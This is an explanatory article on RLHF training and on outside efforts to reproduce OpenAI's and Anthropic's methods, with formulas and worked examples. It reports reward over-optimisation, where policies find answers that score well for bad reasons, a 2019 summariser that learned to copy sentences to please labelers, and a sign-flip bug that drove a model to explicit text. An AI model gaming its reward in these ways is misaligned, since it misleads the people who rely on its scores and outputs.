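# Outside replications and critiques of the RLHF methods of AI companies

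## How RLHF works and what the labs published about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Researchers first tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. Between 2019 and 2022 OpenAI, and later Anthropic, adapted it to language models. It became a standard step in turning a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

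Much of that work appeared in four papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focuses on summarising Reddit posts with larger models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to instructions of all kinds and describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its GPT-3 models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat assistant on separate sets of judgements about helpfulness and harm.

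A reader can follow the method from these papers. Repeating it is harder, because neither company published everything that went into the training.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A newly trained language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text from the internet, so it does not reliably follow instructions. In one sample from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 is asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog and responds with three more story assignments.

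In the first stage of RLHF, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune the model to reproduce them. This produces the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, which the later stages start from. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts.

Bai and colleagues skipped the stage of training on human-written demonstrations. They started from a model they had trained to behave as if a fixed set of example dialogues preceded every conversation. They considered this training closer to prompting than to fine-tuning.

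### The reward model

Writing good answers is slow, and choosing between two answers is much quicker. In the second stage people therefore read a prompt with two or more answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, the score. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs with a loss that amounts to this:

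loss(θ) = −E log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the person preferred and y_l the one that lost. The score the reward model gives an answer is r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards the right order.

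The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and the labs shift their scores to a fixed average before the next step.

The four papers vary this recipe. In 2019 the labelers chose the best of four answers, so the loss generalises from two answers to four. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as written would teach the model to prefer the rejected answers.) For InstructGPT the labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass if they shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch.

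RLHF relies on noisy human judgments. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted the choices of labelers outside its training data with about 70% accuracy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the third stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage can run to hundreds of thousands of answers because people don't have to compare them.

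The danger is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. A policy that trains against it for long enough finds answers that score well for bad reasons, and real quality falls while the score still climbs. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The labs' main defence was to subtract a penalty from the score. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

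where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and this gives the KL penalty its name.

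If a 50-token answer has a score of 1.5 and the policy assigns each token about 1.22 times the probability that the SFT model does, each token adds 0.2 to the log of the probability ratio, for a total of 10. With β at 0.05, the value in the 2020 paper, the penalty is 0.5 and the reward drops to 1.0. The reward would be 1.3 with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and 1.49 with Anthropic's 0.001, where the penalty is only 0.01.

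Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. The labs' papers are less clear about how much the penalty matters. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for its coefficient, β, and found that human ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Bai and colleagues thought that their very small penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". These results need not conflict, since the reward models, data and policies all differed, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward scores. But someone rebuilding the method could not tell from these papers which advice to follow.

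InstructGPT's scores on some public reading comprehension tests fell during reinforcement learning, and strengthening the penalty by raising β a hundredfold did not restore them. Mixing in ordinary training on the original internet text did. This adds another term to the objective, with its own coefficient to tune.

### PPO, the advantage and the value network

The early papers all adjusted the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. For each token, PPO uses a number called the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the result was than expected. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

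The expectation comes from a value network, another model that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. If it predicts 0.4 and the answer earns 1.0, the advantage is roughly 0.6. PPO blends estimates made over one step with estimates made over more steps, using a setting called λ (0.95 in the 2020 paper) to control the mix. Without a value network, the algorithm would still work on average, but the updates would be much noisier, because a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can outscore an excellent answer to a hard one.

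PPO also limits how much the policy gains from any one batch of answers. Its clipped objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

L = E min( w_t A_t , clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

A_t is the advantage of token t. The ratio w_t is the probability the policy now gives that token, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the answer. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer of those two limits, and ε is commonly 0.2.

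Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it, and its advantage is 2. If training raises the probability to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, the clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the objective uses the minimum, 2.4. It reached that value when the probability was 0.12, so raising the probability further on this batch doesn't increase the objective. If the advantage were −2, lowering the probability below 0.08 wouldn't increase it either. Taking the minimum matters when an update moves the probability in the wrong direction. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has risen to 0.15, the minimum is the unclipped −3.0, so lowering the probability still increases the objective.

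Clipping compares the policy with its own version from a few updates earlier, and that reference version is replaced with every batch. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with the SFT model throughout training.

This arrangement is resource-intensive because a run uses the policy, the SFT model, the reward model and the value network. In the 2020 experiments, the policy, reward model and value network were all the same size. Design choices for one model can also affect another. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters because, when it shared them with the policy, early value network updates could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

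Later methods removed parts of this process. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer against the rejected one, relative to the SFT model. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept reinforcement learning but dropped the value network in GRPO, its variant of PPO.

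Evaluation became cheaper too. The labs paid people to compare outputs and reported a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins. Many later studies instead use an LLM judge, a language model that makes the comparisons. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, one judge receives a Reddit question with two answers and outputs 1 or 2 to indicate which one readers would be more likely to upvote. A win rate from such a judge reflects human preferences only to the extent that the judge agrees with people.

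### What each lab released

To repeat an RLHF experiment exactly, an outsider needs the training code, the human comparisons, the starting models and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update). No founding paper came with all of these at full scale.

| Paper | Training code | Human comparisons | Trained models | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
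| Ziegler and colleagues, OpenAI 2019 | Yes, for the simpler variant | Some | Yes, at 124 million parameters | Some in the paper, the rest in the code |
| Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI 2020 | No, only code to run the models | Yes, 64,832 | Yes, at 1.3 billion parameters | Mostly; no clip range |
| Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI 2022 | No | No | No | Mostly; no final learning rate for the policy |
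| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic 2022 | No | Yes | No | Mostly; learning rates only in relative terms |

The 2019 release is the most complete of the four, but it omits part of what the paper describes. Ziegler and colleagues ran their main experiments on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, while the public code works only with the 124-million-parameter version. The code also covers only "offline" training, in which people compare outputs of the original model and the reward model then stays fixed. For summaries, the team got better results by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained that way 71% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues report the learning rates, batch sizes and number of passes over each batch, and say that the remaining PPO settings had "default values". In the README of the code repository, *lm-human-preferences*,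 OpenAI describes the project as archived and warns that the code may no longer work.

For its 2020 work, OpenAI did the reverse, publishing nearly all the data but none of the training code. The README for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) explains how to generate summaries with the trained policy and score them with the trained reward model, but has no command for training either. The paper's appendix supplies many of the missing details. It also says that the team trained each reward model with three to ten random seeds and kept the best, because the seed affected the result. An outsider who uses only one seed would probably get slightly worse results for that reason alone.

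Scale AI (2022), which supplied some of the labelers, noted that the InstructGPT models had become the default on OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which programmers use its models. Outsiders could therefore query the models but not examine their internals. OpenAI's repository, *following-instructions-human-feedback*, offers a model card, sample outputs and the instructions for labelers. SourcePulse's catalogue entry of the same name describes the repository as mainly data and documentation, with no model to run. Many of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's own test page, and OpenAI filtered them for personal information, which may help to explain why it did not release them.

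The InstructGPT appendix is detailed, but it omits the learning rate used for the final policy. Ouyang and colleagues give β, the clip range of 0.2, the batch size of 512 and the run length of 256,000 answers. They report testing learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵, and that without the mixed-in internet text, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged (training broke down). They then picked the models that people rated highest, but do not say which learning rate produced them. Even within the range that did not diverge, the highest rate is about three times the lowest.

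Anthropic made the strongest case for openness and acted on part of it. Bai and colleagues accepted that language models can do harm, but argued that "no such argument can be made for alignment data", and that keeping such data inside separate companies would make safety claims almost impossible to check. They published their helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness ones. Both are now public, and the *Anthropic HH-RLHF* entry on AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset portal, lists them under the permissive MIT licence. The paper announces no release of training code or models. It gives the learning rate for reinforcement learning as 0.01 of the pretraining rate, and the pretraining details are in an earlier Anthropic paper.

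Bai and colleagues also acknowledged that reinforcement learning depends on many "tweaks and tricks" that practitioners find only by experiment, and which can greatly improve stability and performance. These tricks seldom appear in a paper's equations, and much of the outside work consisted of finding them.

### When a finding counts as new

An outside study can appear to correct a lab when it is repeating something the lab had already published in an appendix. So it matters whether a result was already in the lab's paper, only in its released code, or not public at all.

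Over-optimisation belongs under the first heading. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores for the policy agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. An outsider who later shows that scores and quality diverge is confirming this result, perhaps with better measurements or on a different task. The PPO settings described as "default values" in 2019 fall under the second heading, since finding them requires reading the code. InstructGPT's final learning rate falls under the third.

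Little of the code released after 2019 shows how the models were trained. OpenAI released code for running its 2020 models, and neither company released training code for its 2022 assistants, so details left out of those papers are usually unavailable elsewhere. The 2019 code is also imperfect evidence, because it documents runs on a model one-sixth the size of the one in the paper.

An outside study can establish that a trick was "nowhere in public," meaning that nobody else could have learned it from the lab. The lab's engineers may still have known it for years and thought it too dull or too valuable to publish.

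"Outside" here means that the people leading the work did not belong to the lab whose method they examined. Many of them were not academics. Staff of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, wrote several of the studies, as did staff of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and of Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. These companies have more computing power than most universities, but they also have their own products and methods to promote. The originating labs were not independent of each other. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2019 OpenAI paper and the 2022 Anthropic one, so Anthropic's success with RLHF is weaker evidence that people with no ties to OpenAI could have reproduced it from the published account.

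## Rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code

Before anyone rebuilt RLHF for language models, researchers training agents for games and simulated robots had found that PPO programs can differ a good deal from the papers that describe them. PPO succeeded trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy by solving a constrained optimization problem that takes a lot of computation. PPO replaces that constraint with the clipped objective. It also got higher rewards than TRPO in OpenAI's tests, and most people attributed this to the clipping.

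Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues tested that explanation in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). They read OpenAI's PPO code and found nine "code-level optimizations" that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during a run. Most of these work with either algorithm, so they could run PPO without them and TRPO with them. The table gives average rewards on three simulated robots.

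| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

On Hopper, switching algorithms changes the reward by at most 99, while adding the extras raises it by about 370 for PPO and 420 for TRPO. On Humanoid, TRPO with the extras beats PPO.

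The team also ran PPO without clipping. This version scored about the same as ordinary PPO on Humanoid (831 against 806) but lower on Walker2d (2867 against 3292), so clipping may still help on some tasks. The version without clipping also had an advantage in the comparison, because the team searched for its best combination of extras but gave ordinary PPO the standard ones.

Clipping cannot limit the first step of training on a new batch. At that point, the policy is still the one that produced the batch, so every ratio w_t equals 1 and the clip has no effect. The size of the step depends on the optimizer, the routine that converts gradients into changes to the model's parameters, and the step may move the policy outside the limits before clipping applies. In the Humanoid runs that Engstrom and colleagues measured, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limits.

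*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), by a team led by Shengyi Huang, gives a longer list of code choices. The team wanted to reproduce OpenAI's results exactly and did not test which details matter. OpenAI had revised its code several times, so it was unclear which results to reproduce. On the Atari game Breakout, the PPO paper reported a score of about 275, while a 2018 version of the code scored 114 and the last version scored 409. One detail on the list is that OpenAI's code sets ε, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, to 10⁻⁵, which the PPO paper doesn't mention.

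Such a list shows how to copy a program, but some items on it may not help. For instance, the ICLR Blog Track post cites two earlier studies of value clipping, one of which found no benefit and the other some harm.

### Matching OpenAI's learning curves

In October 2023 Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra took the same approach to OpenAI's first RLHF code for language models in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. OpenAI had written the code in TensorFlow 1, a version of Google's machine learning library that few people still used. The three rewrote it in PyTorch, which most researchers had moved to, and ran the old code alongside for comparison.

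The replication covered two tasks from the 2019 paper. The model reads an excerpt from a novel and continues it for 24 tokens, either in a positive mood ("sentiment") or with vivid physical detail ("descriptiveness"). On both tasks, the new program's learning curves, which track quantities such as reward during training, were nearly identical to the old program's.

OpenAI's 2019 code needed eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each. It ran out of memory on the 16-gigabyte version, and TensorFlow 1, which it used, did not work on the newer A100. The team found only one place to rent a suitable machine, Amazon's cloud, for about $31 an hour. Some of OpenAI's text data had also been corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar public datasets.

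The match shows that the new program behaves like the old one when both have the same data and settings. It doesn't test OpenAI's main result, that human judges preferred the trained 774-million-parameter model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The Hugging Face team compared training curves and did not repeat those judgements.

### What the paper stated and what only the code showed

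Much of what the team listed was already in the 2019 paper. The table sorts the details that bear most on training.

| Detail | In the 2019 paper | Added by the code or the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Yes | Nothing of substance |
| Fixed reward of −1 | Yes | The order of the steps |
| Adaptive KL coefficient | Yes, with targets of 6 and 10 | A target of 6 for both tasks; β starts at 0.15 |
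| KL penalty | As a formula for the whole answer | A separate penalty for each token |
| Learning rates | Yes | A steady decline to zero during training |
| Advantage whitening | Only by reference to OpenAI's PPO code | The exact calculation |
| Reward whitening | No | The whole technique |
| Value network's output layer | No | Weights that start at zero |

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature T below 1 before converting them makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If the only two candidates have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.81 at T = 0.7, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for the style tasks. The program must also divide the logits by T when it computes probabilities for PPO and the KL penalty, or it will train on a different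 distribution from the one it sampled from. When the Hugging Face team left out this division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose too quickly and performance got worse.

OpenAI wanted continuations to end at the end of a sentence, to make the labelers' task more natural. The program looks for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cuts the text there and scores what remains. If there is no full stop in that range, it replaces the score with a fixed −1. This penalty is fairly mild. OpenAI rescaled the reward model so that the starting model's answers had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so −1 is only one standard deviation below average. A continuation bad enough to score −2 would therefore have scored higher without a full stop in that range.

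**The adaptive KL coefficient.** Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at very different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let the program adjust β after each batch:

β_new = β × (1 + 0.1 × clip(KL / KL_target − 1, −0.2, 0.2))

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the overshoot is 50%. The formula caps this at 20% and raises β by a tenth of that, or 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153. At that maximum rate, β takes about 35 batches to double. The controller can correct a slow drift during a run of roughly 2,000 batches, but it can do little about a sudden jump.

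The Hugging Face write-up mistakenly describes the divergence as the distance from the "previous policy". The 2019 paper measures it from the fixed starting model, and the documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, which implements the same formula, describes it the same way. The rebuilt runs also used a target divergence of 6 for the sentiment task, whereas the paper gives 10.

The paper applies the KL penalty to the score of a whole answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the penalty is a sum with one term for each token. The program instead applies each term to its token and adds the reward model's score at the last one.

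In the team's example, the prompt is "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". The reward model's score is 0.4, and the figures below use the starting β of 0.15.

| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, starting model | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
| Log probability, policy after an update | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Difference | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
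| −β × difference | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | −0.0953 |
| Reward | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | 0.3047 |

The rewards add up to 0.361, the same total as the paper's formula gives (0.4 − 0.15 × 0.261), but the penalty is divided among the tokens. The policy has made "would" much likelier than the starting model did, so PPO receives a penalty at that token. The other two tokens get small bonuses because the policy has made them less likely. Such bonuses can outweigh the penalties in a single answer, but averaged over many of the policy's own answers, the total is a penalty.

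The Hugging Face write-up has +β in this example where the 2019 equation requires −β. With a plus sign, the total would be 0.439, and the policy would be rewarded for moving away from the starting model. A program with that error could hardly have matched OpenAI's curves, so the error is probably only in the text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a later reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, has the correct minus sign.

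OpenAI's program **whitens** the advantages in each minibatch, rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also whitens the rewards, but adds their original mean back afterwards. For example, nine rewards spaced evenly from 1.2 to 2.0 have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. After whitening, they run from 0.05 to 3.15, still with a mean of 1.6. Since the program rescales the advantages later, whitening the rewards mainly keeps the value network's targets on a steady scale.

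Adding the mean back turns each reward r into r/σ + μ(1 − 1/σ), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, so every token receives the same extra amount. This doesn't affect how answers rank when they all have 24 tokens, but it can favour shorter or longer answers when lengths vary. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found that reward whitening shortened their model's summaries. Swift, a more recent training library, leaves reward whitening off by default.

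Apart from the temperature test and their work on Adam, the Hugging Face team did little to measure what each detail contributes. A few months earlier, researchers at Fudan University had compared how such details affect stability and combined the useful ones in a version of PPO called PPO-max.

### The Adam discrepancy

The team's most original finding concerns Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks. Both programs used it, and the line of code that calls it looks the same in both libraries. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It divides m by √v so that parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also shrinks the updates to parameters whose gradients are tiny.

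Both averages start at zero and are too small during the first steps, so Adam corrects them by dividing by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the number of the step. (These two βs are Adam's own settings, usually 0.9 and 0.999, and have nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) PyTorch adds ε after correcting v, and TensorFlow in effect adds it before. With α as the learning rate, the two updates are

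PyTorch: α · m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ))

TensorFlow: α · m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε)

They differ only in the last term. Both forms appear in the original Adam paper, so neither library has a bug. But the same value of ε means different things in the two libraries, above all at the start. With ε at 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's term is:

| Step t | ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ) | TensorFlow's ε is larger by a factor of |
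|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 |

The effect of this difference depends on the size of the gradient. On the first step, a parameter with a gradient of 10⁻⁵ moves by half the learning rate in PyTorch and by about 3% of it in TensorFlow, a 16-fold difference. With a gradient of 0.01, the two steps differ by only about 3%. PyTorch therefore makes larger early updates mainly to parameters with very small gradients.

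To isolate the effect, the Hugging Face team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and fed them to their own. They did this once with PyTorch's Adam and once with a version they wrote to follow TensorFlow's formula. These are the results after two epochs of training:

| | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the policy before the update | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
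| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's, measured by KL, and triggered clipping 4.4 times as often. Swapping the optimizer's formula removed nearly all of the difference, which is strong evidence that ε was the cause. As Engstrom and colleagues had found with robots, PPO's clipping did not keep probability ratios within the clip range. The range was 0.2, but one token became 1.81 times as likely as before with PyTorch's Adam.

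The practical consequences are less certain. With the smallest GPT-2, the team found that the two versions of Adam gave about the same final performance. With GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's version caused early spikes in both the reward and the KL divergence. In one sentiment run the divergence reached 17.5, almost three times the target, which the team took as a sign of over-optimisation. They concluded that the problem is worse in larger models, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Huang and colleagues later trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in PyTorch, listing a close relative of Adam with ε at 10⁻⁵, and their results improved with size. Their learning rate and task were different, so this doesn't disprove the effect in GPT-2 XL, but it shows that good results are possible without copying TensorFlow's formula.

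Nobody could have found this difference by reading only the 2019 paper and OpenAI's code, because it is inside the libraries. Engstrom and colleagues had explicitly treated the choice between PyTorch and TensorFlow as separate from the code-level changes they studied. For RLHF, however, the choice of library did change the algorithm, at least in the early updates.

### Summarisation and OpenAI's own disclosures

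The Hugging Face team did not reproduce the other half of the 2019 paper, on summarising news articles and Reddit posts. One training run took almost four days, which would cost about $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward went up, but the summaries looked overfitted and showed little of the "smart copier" behaviour that OpenAI had reported. A smart copier copies whole sentences from the source and skips the unhelpful opening.

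This is weak evidence against OpenAI's result, because the public code covers only offline training and the smallest GPT-2, a version of the experiment that OpenAI had not recommended. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, had already reported that the offline approach "performed poorly" for summaries.

OpenAI also reported problems with its successful runs. Labelers preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues treated these figures as a warning. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, and labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

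They attributed the copying to the labelers' incentive to work fast. OpenAI had told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. A copied sentence is usually true and quick to check, so a labeler could save effort by picking whichever summary copied. The reward model learned this preference, and the policy then learned to copy. A better reward model would not have helped, because the fault was in the human judgements.

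Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often people agreed on the best of four samples, where guessing would produce 25% agreement. Two researchers agreed about 60% of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for agreement between a researcher and a labeler. The main text lists 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries, but the appendix lists 44% and 38%, and gives the main text's numbers as the agreement between pairs of labelers. In both versions, researchers agreed with labelers much less than with one another.

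The best-known disclosure is that someone at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising the code. That alone would normally produce gibberish, but the same mistake also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest scores while keeping it close to natural language. OpenAI had instructed labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even in response to innocent prompts.

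The researchers were asleep at the time and found the problem only after training finished. In both the paper and the announcement, they suggested giving labelers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

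## Reproducing OpenAI's summarisation results

OpenAI replaced its 2019 approach to summarisation long before the Hugging Face team struggled to get good summaries from the old code. For the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and supervised the labelers more closely, and the summaries improved a great deal. OpenAI's training code was not available, so anyone repeating the work had to rebuild the training from the paper and from code that only runs the finished models.

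### What OpenAI found in 2020

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". OpenAI collected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned its models to write similar ones. It then ran several rounds of human comparisons, reward model training and PPO, adding summaries from newer policies to the comparisons.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the Reddit summaries, 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than the smaller policy. About a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size is due to its longer summaries.

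These figures are more trustworthy than the 96% from 2019, when labelers rewarded copied sentences. This time OpenAI trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The comparison with supervised learning was less fair, because the policy benefited from thousands of hours of labelers' work, while the supervised models had only what Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would require paying labelers to spend the same time writing good summaries for a model to imitate, which they considered too expensive. Their result shows that RLHF beats imitating Reddit users, but not whether labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

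### CarperAI's two attempts

CarperAI, a group that builds open-source tools for RLHF, made the first public attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results, described in Weights & Biases' January 2023 tutorial *Implementing RLHF*. The team trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and measured the summaries only with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. PPO lowered the ROUGE score, as it had in OpenAI's experiments, and CarperAI invited readers to judge some samples. The ROUGE scores are weak evidence of whether the reproduction succeeded, because OpenAI had found that ROUGE agreed with labelers only about half the time on its policies' summaries.

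Later that year, *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi et al., 2023) reported a fuller attempt with human annotators. It used models from the open Pythia family with 440 million to 20 billion parameters. At the two largest sizes, annotators preferred the PPO policy's summaries to the SFT model's more than 70% of the time.

The team concluded that its win rates were comparable to those in the original work. But its chart compares them with OpenAI's win rate against human-written summaries, which is a different baseline from the team's. The team also departed from OpenAI's settings by using a KL coefficient β of 0.005, a tenth of OpenAI's, and updating only eight of the policy's layers. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer summaries from RLHF to those from supervised training alone, but it doesn't test the 61% figure.

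### The 2024 reproduction

Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's recipe more closely. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and ran every stage with four random seeds. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. The rate OpenAI chose for PPO on its 1.3-billion-parameter model was five times as high. Huang and colleagues published their code, models and training logs, including logs of failed runs.

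"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" used GPT-3.5 instead of human labelers to compare summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. It also ranked the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies above the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. Win rates rose with model size, as in OpenAI's 2020 results.

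| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's agreement with human labels | 0.628 | 0.669 | 0.689 |
| Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 0.4 | 0.726 | 0.767 |

An accuracy of 0.689, where guessing would give 0.5, is reasonable because disagreement among people limits how high accuracy can go. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. OpenAI's own 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with them 62% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the summaries. Accuracy also improves with scale at a similar rate. It rises by about 2.2 percentage points for each doubling in size from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Stiennon and colleagues reported about 1.8.

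The averages hide a lot of variation. The smallest reward model scored 0.508 on one batch of comparisons and 0.771 on another. The validation data is also more varied than the training data, with summaries from 241 pairings of models compared with 47.

Other researchers have since reused the recipe. For example, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), which studies how to learn a reward from example answers without human comparisons, trains the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on the same Reddit data with the same learning rate, batch sizes and β. This shows that the settings work as a starting point for others, but it isn't a second test of the win rates.

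### How a model learns to stop

Several details on Huang and colleagues' list concern the EOS token, which marks the end of an answer. Mistakes in handling this token can spoil a training run without causing an error message.

Training programs add padding tokens to shorter texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. They leave the padding out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. Many programmers use the end-of-sequence (EOS) token as padding for convenience, but then the real EOS token at the end of each summary is left out of the loss too. The model never learns to produce an EOS token, and it often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. CarperAI's tutorial used the EOS token as padding in its reward model code. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

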